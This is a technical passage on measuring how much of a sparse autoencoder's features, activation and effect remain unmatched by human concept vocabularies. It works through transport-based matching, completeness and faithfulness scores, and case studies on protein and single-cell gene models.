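A map can mislead even when every match in it is well tested. Suppose it lists 600 SAE features from a bird classifier, each with a good F1 score for some bird attribute and a clear margin over the best random feature. The map covers almost all of the SAE's features if there are 650, but only 2 percent if there are 30,000. The list looks the same in both cases because it includes only features with a match. Readers also need the *unmatched mass*, the share that no concept in the vocabulary accounts for.

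### By count, by activation and by effect

Take an invented SAE with *k* = 1,000 features, of which 600 match a bird attribute and 400 match none. Let *U* be the set of unmatched features, *s*ⱼ(*x*) the strength of feature *j* on photograph *x*, and *e*ⱼ the average change in the prediction when someone switches feature *j* off. The unmatched mass can then mean any of these shares:

$$u_{\text{count}} = \frac{|U|}{k}, \qquad u_{\text{act}} = \frac{\sum_{j\in U}\sum_x s_j(x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_x s_j(x)}, \qquad u_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_{j\in U} e_j}{\sum_{j} e_j}.$$

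| Measure | Unmatched share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count of features | 40% | How much of the dictionary has no name? |
| Activation | 60% | How much of the activity on a typical photograph has no name? |
| Effect on the output | 15% | How much does the prediction depend on features with no name? |

These figures are compatible. The 400 features may include some for foliage and blurred backgrounds, which are active on most photographs but hardly affect the predicted species. Someone looking for new concepts would start from the count, which is the number of candidates to examine. Researchers who study models of cells often publish its complement, the share of features that received an annotation. An auditor would care more about the 15 percent, but that figure is an average. An unmatched feature for spotted breasts could determine the prediction for every photograph of one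 rare species and barely change the average, so the auditor should also compute the share for each species.

The share of features that match no concept depends heavily on the dictionary. If a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits one matched feature into ten narrower ones that also match, the unmatched share falls even though the model hasn't changed. The unmatched features' share of total activation depends on how features are scaled. Doubling a feature's strength and halving the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the feature's weight in the total, so all directions should be scaled to length 1 first.

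The activation share also counts all of a matched feature's activation as explained by the concept, even on photographs where the concept is absent. If a quarter of the matched features' activation falls on such photographs, another 10 percent of the total is unexplained, and the unmatched share is 70 percent instead of 60.

### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

All these shares leave out whatever the SAE did not turn into features. This is the error **a** − **â**, where **a** is the activation vector and **â** is the SAE's reconstruction. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict the error from **a** for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The formula explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, which means much of the error is systematic.

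The predictable part was smaller in larger SAEs, which suggests that it includes features a bigger SAE would capture. When the number of active features was fixed, the other part stayed about the same size in the middle layers regardless of SAE size. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on that part alone, the features were harder to interpret. Both parts worsened the language model's predictions in proportion to their size. A mapper therefore can't dismiss the error as noise or expect a bigger SAE to turn all of it into features people can name.

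The effect share misses this error because of its baseline. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define the *splice cost* as the increase in a language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. They define a feature's *importance* as the further increase from also switching that feature off. If the 15 percent in the example comes from importances, it leaves out the splice cost, which can be large. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), inserting one SAE into the small language model Pythia 160M reduced the model's performance to about that of a version trained on only 10 percent of the data.

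Mappers often report the SAE's error as a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which can look far better than it is. In some language models, a few extremely large values put nearly all of the variation in a layer along a single direction. If that direction holds a share *w* of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main direction}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

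SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. With *w* near 1, the second term is also tiny, no matter how badly the SAE reconstructs the rest. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

The same direction distorts the effect share. SAEs trained from different random starting values rebuild it from different sets of features, whose other components cancel out. Switching off one feature breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, even if the feature corresponds to nothing in particular. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A mapper who found no concept for such features would report a large unmatched effect that partly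 reflects how the SAE was initialised. Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely solved the problem. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 features then recurred. The two Gemma models that Delisle and Tan tested did not have the problem.

### Concepts without a feature

Human concepts can also go unmatched. Suppose the vocabulary in the example has 112 bird attributes, and the 600 matched features cover only 84 of them. Then 25 percent of the concepts have no matching feature. This share can be high even when few features are unmatched, because hundreds of features may match the same few attributes.

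A concept may have no matching feature because the classifier never learned it, because the SAE failed to isolate it, or because too few photographs show it. Training a second, simple classifier to predict each of the 28 missing attributes from the same layer's activations helps distinguish these causes. If it succeeds on "notched tail", the activations contain the information and the SAE failed to isolate it.

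### Matching two whole sets

Finding the best concept for each feature separately doesn't show how well the two sets fit together. "Striped belly" may be the best match for ten features and "notched tail" for none. Optimal transport matches all the features and concepts at once. It gives each feature *i* a mass *a*ᵢ and each concept *j* a mass *b*ⱼ, with the masses on each side adding up to 1. A number *C*ᵢⱼ, such as 1 minus the F1 score, measures how badly feature *i* fits concept *j*. The method then looks for the *plan* that minimizes the sum of πᵢⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ over all pairs, where πᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from feature *i* to concept *j*.

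In the *balanced* version, which Im, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Shape-of-You*, set out before relaxing it, all the mass has to move:

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = a_i, \qquad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = b_j.$$

The plan measures the count if all features have equal mass, and the activation share if each feature's mass is proportional to its activation.

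In an invented case with two features and two concepts, each has a mass of 0.5, and the costs are:

| | *c*₁: striped belly | *c*₂: notched tail |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₁: active on striped bellies | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| *f*₂: active on blurred backgrounds | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Matching *f*₁ to *c*₁ and *f*₂ to *c*₂ gives a total of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The opposite pairing gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. Because balanced transport must match *f*₂ to some concept, it uses the pairing with the lower total, which matches the blurred backgrounds to "notched tail".

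Other fields have the same problem. Im and colleagues match patches between two photographs, where a part visible in one may be hidden in the other. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives the example of cell populations measured at two times. Some cells die and others multiply in between, so a transport plan that matches every cell across the two times would be biologically wrong.

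Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use balanced optimal transport to compare two SAE features at a time rather than to match whole sets. They treat each feature as a distribution over the contexts where it is most active, which gives a distance between features in different layers. They then pair each feature with its nearest neighbour, however far away it is, so the unmatched mass is zero by construction.

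### The price of leaving something unmatched

*Partial* transport allows mass to stay where it is, at a price. In the version that *Linear Optimal Partial Transport Embedding* (2023) describes, a penalty λ applies to every unit left over on either side:

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} + \lambda\Big(1-\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\Big) + \lambda\Big(1-\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\Big).$$

The two penalty terms, one for features and one for concepts, are equal here because each side has a total mass of 1. No feature or concept may use more than its own mass. For the bird example, the costs are:

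| Plan | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Match both pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Match only *f*₁ to *c*₁ | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 |
| Match nothing | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A penalty of λ = 0.3 leaves both *f*₂ and *c*₂ unmatched, while λ = 0.5 restores the forced match. Leaving one unit unmatched on each side adds 2λ to the total cost, so a pair whose cost is above 2λ is never worth matching. In this example, with the features, concepts and pair costs held fixed, the unmatched share is 100 percent for penalties below 0.05, 50 percent between 0.05 and 0.45, and zero above 0.45. Because the unmatched share depends on the penalty, anyone who publishes the result has to justify the penalty used.

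Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, fix the fraction *s* of the mass to be matched, rather than fixing a penalty. They compare neurons in two networks, or points in two people's brain scans, by their responses to the same inputs. In one simulation, candidate A contained counterparts of all 100 neurons in a reference network, plus 60 neurons of pure noise. Candidate B had 100 neurons, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference network. Balanced matching wrongly rated B as more similar to the reference, with an average correlation of 0.415 for B and 0.339 for A. Partial matching rated A as more similar, with 0.715 for A and 0.645 for B.

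Kapoor and colleagues choose *s* by plotting the total cost against the matched fraction and looking for the elbow, where the cost starts to climb steeply. In the bird example, the cost rises by 0.1 per unit of mass up to *s* = 0.5 and by 0.9 after that, so the elbow is at 0.5. Real curves are rarely so clear. In another of their simulations, populations of 120 and 190 neurons contained 100 genuine pairs. The elbow fell at 0.47, although the genuine neurons made up 0.53 of the larger population, so the method left out some genuine neurons. They call the elbow a heuristic and a user-dependent choice, and warn that its position on a smooth curve may be an artefact.

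They also show that a cleaner match can leave out many points. For one pair of visual areas, the share of matched points that belonged to corresponding areas in both brains rose from 0.833 to 0.971, but only 42 percent of the points remained in the comparison. For ten of the 15 pairs, the gain was at most 0.01.

*Unbalanced* transport replaces the fixed price with a penalty that grows as the matched masses depart from the original ones. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

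$$\min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{r}\,\|\,\mathbf{a}) + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{q}\,\|\,\mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{r}\,\|\,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \Big(r_i\log\frac{r_i}{a_i} - r_i + a_i\Big).$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the mass that feature *i* sends out and *q*ⱼ is the mass that concept *j* receives. As ρ grows, the solution approaches balanced transport. In the bird example, a pair with cost *C* gets matched for a share *e*^(−*C*/2ρ) of its mass. This share is 85 percent for *f*₁ and 22 percent for *f*₂ when ρ = 0.3, and 90 and 41 percent when ρ = 0.5. The total unmatched mass is 47 percent at ρ = 0.3 and 34 percent at ρ = 0.5, whereas partial transport gave 50 percent and zero for the same two numbers. The KL version drops part of the good match and keeps part of the bad one. Peyré notes that a total-variation penalty acts more like partial transport,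 with mass either kept or dropped. Both the form and the size of the penalty therefore need to be justified.

Using a single penalty for everything left unmatched also forces a compromise. In simulated ocean-wave data from two instruments, *Take It or Leave It* (2026) found that low penalties left real wave energy unmatched, while high penalties also matched noise. It therefore lets the penalty vary from point to point on each side of the match. A mapper could do the same by setting a higher penalty for leaving out a concept that a simple classifier reads easily from the layer, but each individual penalty would need its own justification.

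The random baselines for F1 offer one way to set the penalty λ for a feature map. The best of 4,096 random features typically reaches an F1 of 0.19 on a concept that applies to 10 percent of the photographs, so a match with a lower F1 is no better than chance. If the cost of a match is 1 minus F1, 2λ should not exceed 0.81, which puts λ at about 0.4 or below. This keeps the blurred backgrounds from being matched to "notched tail". The mapper should still publish the unmatched share for a range of penalties to show how much it depends on the exact choice.

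### How much of the prediction the concepts reproduce

A low unmatched share doesn't prove that the matched concepts are enough to produce the model's answers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a *completeness score* to test this:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

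*A*model is the model's accuracy, *A*random is the accuracy of guessing, and *A*concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores alone. *A*concepts is estimated by training a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, then passing these through the rest of the model. If the model gets 82 percent of cases right, the concepts 62 percent and guessing 2 percent, the completeness is (62 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 0.75.

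In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model outputs 1 when an odd number of ten independent yes-or-no concepts are present, and each is present half the time. Someone who knows nine of them can only guess the output, so the completeness is 0. The missing concept is 10 percent of the concepts by count, and also 10 percent by effect, because switching off any one of the ten changes the output equally often. The effect share adds up separate effects, so it can be badly wrong when concepts interact.

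A high completeness score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Yeh and colleagues point out that a set of concepts can be complete even if people can't make sense of them. Leakage, where the scores for individual concepts carry information that the concepts themselves don't contain, can also raise the completeness score without improving the explanation.

### Testing the explanation that people see

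In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja object to the small network in the completeness test. An explanation is *faithful* if it represents the model's own computation. Testing this requires a *surrogate*, a rule that computes an output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader must do to get from the concepts to the answer. They also argue that it should use everything in the explanation, and that researchers should compare its outputs with the model's on all classes, not just the predicted one.

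Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum. If the explanation gives class *i* a set of concepts with scores *p*ᵢₖ and importances αᵢₖ, the surrogate's output for that class is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,p_{ik}.$$

This has the same form as the last layer of the classifiers they studied. They compare the surrogate with the model in two ways. One is the average absolute difference between the raw class scores. The other converts the scores to probabilities *p* (from the model) and *p̂* (from the surrogate) and computes

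$$\text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac12 \sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|,$$

averaged over the pictures. EMD stands for earth mover's distance, another name for the cost of balanced transport. Here it is the share of probability that would have to move from one class to another. If the model gives 0.7 to one species and 0.3 to a second, and the surrogate gives 0.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.2 although both favour the same species.

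No dataset lists the true faithfulness of explanations, so Kumar and Ahuja made three whose order they knew. The first copied the classifier's own last-layer weights and was perfect. The second kept the right concept directions but had random importances, and the third was entirely random. They compared SURF with Yeh and colleagues' surrogate and with one from ICE, another method for finding concepts. These are the errors in the probabilities, averaged over ten runs:

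| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | Yeh and colleagues' surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Entirely random | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate doesn't use the importances, so its results can't show that they are wrong. Yeh and colleagues' surrogate performed best with the random explanation. Random directions still carry information about a picture, and a network with a million learned parameters can probably use that information.

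They then used SURF to test seven methods that find concepts without human labels, allowing each five concepts per class. On a classifier for 101 kinds of object, an SAE did best, with an error of 0.195. It picked the same class as the model on 99.2 percent of the pictures, but it distributed nearly a fifth of the probability differently. ICE agreed with the model almost as often, on 98.9 percent of the pictures, but had an error of 0.628. Agreement on the top class is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. On a model that estimates age from a photograph, the SAE's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average, more than two-thirds of the model's own error of 5.14 years.

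Extra concepts didn't reliably help. The SAE's results improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and its successor HU-MCD got steadily better before levelling off. Both describe a concept by several directions instead of one. MCD reaches full coverage of the activations by adding a final "concept" that, like the residual codes in ICD-10, contains whatever the others leave out. Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero because nobody can interpret it or show it to a user.

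The benchmark covers only a model's last layer, where a weighted sum approximates the computation reasonably well. Its errors can come from both missing concepts and wrong importance values, so an error of 0.195 does not mean that 19.5 percent of the model is unmatched. The concepts in these explanations are directions that nobody has yet matched to a vocabulary, and labeling them poorly can lose more information.

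### Replacing features with their labels

Paulo and Belrose tested the labels. They trained a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but approximates one block of a network, on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each of the transcoder's 32,768 features, and Llama 3 8B predicted the features' activations from these labels. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the real activations with these predictions and ran the rest of Pythia.

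Pythia did about as badly with all the features replaced as with the transcoder's output set to zero. An SAE in the same layer gave similar results. Every feature had a label, so counting unlabeled features would put the unmatched mass at zero, but the labels reproduced almost none of the layer's contribution to the output.

The main cause was false alarms. Only 32 of the features can be active at once. If the predictor correctly recognised an inactive feature 99 percent of the time, it would still mark more than 300 inactive features as active. Its actual rate was about 80 percent, or more than 6,000 false alarms per word. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions so that each feature was predicted to be active about as often as it should be, but this also removed many correct predictions. A stronger predictor or longer labels might do better. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing labels by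 contrasting very similar features, so that each label also rules out the cases where its feature is inactive.

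## Matching in practice with proteins, cells and genomes

Biologists have named thousands of protein parts, gene functions and stretches of DNA, and curators maintain these names in public databases. Several AI models were trained on raw biological data without these names, so researchers can compare the models' features with an independent vocabulary.

### Features that cover part of a protein annotation

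A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn by filling in hidden letters. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of a small ESM-2 model with 8 million parameters. Each layer has 320 neurons, and each SAE has 10,240 features. Their vocabulary was 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have reviewed. Many of these concepts are *domains*, sections of a protein that fold and function as a unit and can be hundreds of amino acids long.

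The features were often much more specific than the annotations. Feature 7653, for example, is active on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is found in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It had perfect precision on the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set. But because it is inactive on nearly all of each domain's amino acids, its recall was only 0.011 and its F1 was about 0.02.

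Simon and Zou adjusted F1 so that it would not penalise such features. They still computed precision per amino acid, but computed recall per domain:

$$P = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the concept}}{\text{all active amino acids}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{domains with an active amino acid}}{\text{all domains}}.$$

Feature 7653 is active somewhere in every tyrosine recombinase domain they tested, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.0.

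The feature is therefore narrower than the concept if we count amino acids, but matches it exactly if we count domains, so anyone making a map has to state which they count. Someone who took the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" literally could use the feature to find proteins with this domain, but would be badly wrong about where the domain begins and ends. This mistake wouldn't show up in the adjusted score, because a feature that covered the whole domain would also score 1.0.

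Simon and Zou counted a feature as matched if its adjusted F1 with some concept exceeded 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. Up to 2,548 SAE features per layer matched, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons per layer matched, covering 15 concepts. Part of this gap exists because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The matches make up 25 percent of the features in a layer and 14 percent of the neurons. The increase from 15 to 143 concepts is better evidence that the SAE separated concepts that the neurons mix together.

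They also shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the result. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, which suggests that the domain matches in the original model depend on what it learned. Hundreds of the new features did match a single type of amino acid. A feature of this kind therefore shows little about what the model has learned, like the "coffee" features that an SAE can find in an untrained language model.

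### Broader features and gaps in the database

An adjusted F1 of 0.5 still allows many false alarms. If a feature finds every domain, its recall is 1 and its precision is

$$P = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1},$$

so at an F1 of 0.5, two-thirds of the feature's active amino acids lie outside the concept.

Simon and Zou found three similar features labeled "TonB-dependent receptor". These receptors sit in the outer membrane of bacteria and contain a beta barrel, a sheet of protein rolled into a tube. Feature 1503 had an F1 of 0.998 and is close to an exact match. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they also respond to beta barrels in other proteins. By the formula above, their precision would be 0.66 and 0.44 at perfect recall. Both are broader matches, and "beta barrel" would describe them better. A search for TonB-dependent receptors with the weaker feature might return more wrong positions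 than right ones.

Some apparent false alarms were due to missing labels in Swiss-Prot. Feature 939 is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro, which combines several databases of protein families and domains, lists the motif for that protein. Feature 436 revealed a similar omission for the peptidase S1 domain. A third feature suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody has yet confirmed those sites in the laboratory. The three examples show that measured precision can be too low, but not how often this happens.

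Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20 percent of the features across layers. Simon and Zou also had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, including unmatched ones, and scored the descriptions by the usual correlation between predicted and actual activity. The median correlation was 0.72, and the scores hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. One description was of the hexapeptide beta helix, a spiral-shaped structure that has no Swiss-Prot annotation. However, Claude was also given database information about the test proteins, and it predicted only the highest activation in each protein. A description could therefore score well and still be wrong about which amino acids activate the feature.

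The catalogue of short protein motifs is particularly incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that curators had entered only about 350 motifs in a leading database, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif resource, by 2025, because finding each one takes laborious experiments. An unmatched protein feature may therefore respond to a real motif that nobody has catalogued.

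Even a correct label can leave out how a feature affects the model. Three of Simon and Zou's features are active on the amino acid glycine specifically where it occurs at every third position, as in collagen. When Simon and Zou increased one of these features at a single glycine, the model also gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. Increasing features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the edited position. The label "glycine" fits both groups, so it doesn't distinguish their effects.

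### Larger models and larger dictionaries

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. They trained SAEs of two designs, TopK and Matryoshka, with 20,480 features each. They used 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and the same adjusted F1. The table shows how many concepts had a matching feature, with both results where the two designs differ.

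| Type of concept | Concepts tested | Matched, 8 million parameters | Matched, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 50 and 72 | 193 and 195 |
| Regions | 55 | 10 and 13 | 19 and 20 |
| Motifs | 37 | 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| All types | 476 | 72 and 95 | 233 |

The larger model's features matched 49 percent of the concepts, compared with 15 and 20 percent for the smaller model's. Nearly all of the gain came from domains. Most of the motifs named in Swiss-Prot remained unmatched. The table doesn't show whether the model lacks them or the SAEs failed to isolate them.

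An SAE can match many of the concepts in a vocabulary even when most of its features match none. The best SAE for the larger model produced 2,677 matching pairs of a feature and a concept. Even if every pair involved a different feature, 87 percent of the SAE's features would have no match. The share of concepts matched can also vary between studies of the same model. With the same small version of ESM-2, Simon and Zou matched up to 143 of 433 concepts, while Parsan and colleagues matched at most 95 of 476 with different SAEs and a slightly different list.

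Biohub, a research organisation, has since released SAEs for its protein model ESMC, with dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* gives a protein example of feature splitting: a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, which is broader than the concept "zinc finger", while a larger dictionary may have a separate feature for zinc fingers. AI agents wrote the descriptions of the 16,384 features in the most studied SAE, and they apply only to that dictionary.

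### Splitting one label by local shape

Several features can match different parts of one domain and all receive its name. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used the shape of the protein chain to tell such features apart. For each amino acid, they took a window of 21 positions from the protein's predicted structure and computed 44 numbers describing how the chain bends and twists there, which parts come close to each other and, more coarsely, which amino acids the window contains. They trained a classifier for each SAE feature to predict from these numbers where in a protein the feature is active.

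They scored the classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision over all cutoffs. Perfect predictions score 1, and random ones score around 0.01 because the features are active on about 1 percent of amino acids. To test significance, they shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times and corrected for the number of features tested. The table shows the results for three layers of the small ESM-2 model, as shares of all features. The last column combines two of their published figures.

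| Layer | Significant match with an InterPro label | Significant match with local geometry | Geometry with PR-AUC above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 84% | 4% |
| 4 | 61% | 93% | 17% |
| 6 | 68% | 94% | 8% |

The 94 percent figure alone would be very misleading about how well geometry describes the features, because most of the significant matches predict the active positions poorly. Setlur and colleagues therefore concentrate on features that score above 0.3.

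They next looked at groups of features that share an InterPro label, and counted a group as distinguishable if its features' classifiers relied on clearly different measurements. By this standard, geometry distinguished 71 of 120 groups in layer 2, 448 of 578 in layer 4 and 31 of 45 in layer 6. The criterion is indirect because two classifiers can rely on different measurements even when their features are active in the same places, especially if both classifiers are weak.

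A group of four features in layer 4 provides more direct evidence. All four have the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", and each of their classifiers scored above 0.65. On the example protein, one feature is active at both ends of a region rich in helices and another in the middle of that region. A third covers the links to a second such region, and the fourth covers the second region itself. Across proteins that activate these features, 81 percent of the comparisons showed no overlap. All four are narrower matches at the level of amino acids, although their shared label makes them look interchangeable.

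Geometry can also describe model features on proteins with no database labels. Setlur and colleagues applied their classifiers to 50,000 protein families known only from DNA in environmental samples. On these proteins, 420 features in layer 6 had a median PR-AUC above 0.5, and at least one feature reached that level in 16 percent of the families.

The structures came from AlphaFold, another AI model, so features and geometry could agree because the two models have similar biases. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and they checked a few cases against experimentally measured structures. In a preliminary test, switching off geometry-related features had a larger effect on ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids are close together than switching off comparable features did. This links some of the features to the model's predictions, although this version of ESM-2 cannot predict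 a full structure.

### Gene lists and the enrichment test

Geneformer and scGPT are models of gene activity, each trained on about 30 million cells. Both take a cell as a list of its genes, ranked by activity for Geneformer and paired with measured activity levels for scGPT. Each layer has one set of activations per gene, so a feature can be active on some of a cell's genes and not others.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a TopK SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. The Geneformer SAEs used 2,000 cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT SAEs used 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. The resulting atlas contains 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. The Geneformer total adds up 18 layers and includes features that match no known concept, though Kendiukhov describes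 it as at least 82,525 biological concepts. Only 2 to 3 percent of the features in one layer have a similar direction in the next, so the same concept could easily recur as different features in different layers.

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active on average and compared them with gene sets from five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome group genes by process or pathway, STRING records interactions between proteins, and TRRUST lists the genes that particular proteins regulate. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one if the 20 genes were random. With *N* genes in total, *K* of them in the set, and *h* of the feature's *n* = 20 genes in the set, that probability is

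$$p = \sum_{i=h}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

After correction for multiple tests, 52.4 percent of the Geneformer features and 31.0 percent of the scGPT features had at least one significant gene set.

This is a much weaker kind of match than a high F1. Suppose 200 of 20,000 genes belong to a pathway, and five of a feature's top 20 genes are among them. Twenty random genes would include 0.2 pathway genes on average, and the probability of five or more is about 1.3 in a million, which is significant even after correction for 10,000 gene sets. Yet 15 of the feature's top 20 genes lie outside the pathway, so a reader who saw only the pathway's name would be wrong about most of them. The list also misses 195 of the pathway's genes. On these gene lists the match is overlapping, with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.025.

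Most annotated features also have several labels. The Geneformer atlas contains 336,067 significant pairs of a feature and a gene set, nearly eight per annotated feature on average. Some of these sets are near-duplicates from different databases, but naming a feature after one set still discards the others.

In Geneformer, the annotated share fell from 59 percent in the first layer to 45 percent in the middle, then rose to 56 percent a few layers later. Kendiukhov suggests that the middle layers perform intermediate computations that are hard to express in single database terms. The lower share for scGPT, 31.0 percent compared with 52.4 percent for Geneformer, may be due to how scGPT receives gene activity, but the two SAE sets also used different cells and dictionary sizes. The difference is therefore poor evidence that Geneformer has learned more biology.

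### Unannotated features in the cell atlas

Kendiukhov used two tests to find out whether the unannotated Geneformer features are noise. The first was a search for groups of unannotated features with similar top-20 gene lists. Only 2 to 3 percent of the unannotated features belonged to such groups, well below Kendiukhov's target of 10 percent. Some of the groups corresponded to known cellular machinery, such as ribosomal proteins.

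In the second test, Kendiukhov linked features that were active together more often than expected (co-activation) and divided each layer into modules, or groups of closely linked features. Between 95 and 98.5 percent of the unannotated features shared a module with annotated ones. The last column of the table adds a comparison from the atlas's own figures.

| Layer | Unannotated features | In a group with similar gene lists | In a module with annotated features | All features in any module |
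|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,906 | 2.5% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 2,193 | 3.1% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| 11 | 2,015 | 2.3% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 17 | 2,426 | 2.4% | 96.2% | 97.7% |

Kendiukhov gives three reasons for caution about the second test. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which cover nearly every feature, so an unannotated feature is almost certain to share one with annotated features. Features can also be active together for statistical rather than biological reasons. Finally, nobody tested the unannotated features by changing genes in real cells. The last column supports the first reason, because unannotated features were no more likely to be in a module than features in general.

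Kendiukhov concludes that most of the unannotated features are not random noise, but leaves open whether they are biologically meaningful. Even the conclusion that they are not noise depends mainly on the co-activation test. Naming each unannotated feature after its module would be a mistake because many different features would get the same name. In the first layer, for instance, 1,906 features would share just six names, such as "metabolism" and "translation".

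### Switching off features and knocking down genes

An enrichment label describes where a feature is active. To test how features affect the model's output, Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer to zero, one at a time, and compared the average change in output for genes in the feature's annotation with the change for all other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36, and 60 percent of the features had a ratio above 2. The highest was 114.5, for a feature labelled as limiting cell differentiation, but the change for other genes was close to zero in that case, which makes the ratio very large.

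These results show that the features affect the output and that the effect is usually stronger for the annotated genes. But some of that difference follows from the method, because the annotation comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and setting a feature to zero directly changes only the positions where it was active. Comparing the annotated genes with other genes on which the feature is equally active would test the label more strictly.

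In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. Kendiukhov had not kept the cells' original gene measurements and gave every gene the value 1.0 instead. The model therefore received unrealistic input, so the result neither supports nor refutes the scGPT labels.

Kendiukhov then tested whether the Geneformer features follow gene regulation. A transcription factor is a protein that turns other genes up or down, and TRRUST lists known targets for many of them. The test used data from K562 cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene at a time with CRISPRi. If a feature captures what a transcription factor controls, the feature should respond when that factor is reduced, and the feature's top genes should include the factor's targets.

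Of 100 reduced genes, 92 changed at least one feature in layer 11. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among them, or 6.2 percent, changed features whose top genes were enriched for their known targets. Kendiukhov had set a goal of 30 percent. If each of the 48 tests had a 5 percent false positive rate, we would expect two or three positive results by chance.

K562 is a single cell type, so Kendiukhov also trained SAEs on a mixture of K562 and the immune, kidney and lung cells. With these SAEs, five of the 48 factors succeeded, but they included none of the original three, which suggests random variation. Kendiukhov attributes the failure to Geneformer itself. The evidence for this is incomplete because the new SAEs had the same design and dictionary size as the old ones, and TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory links.

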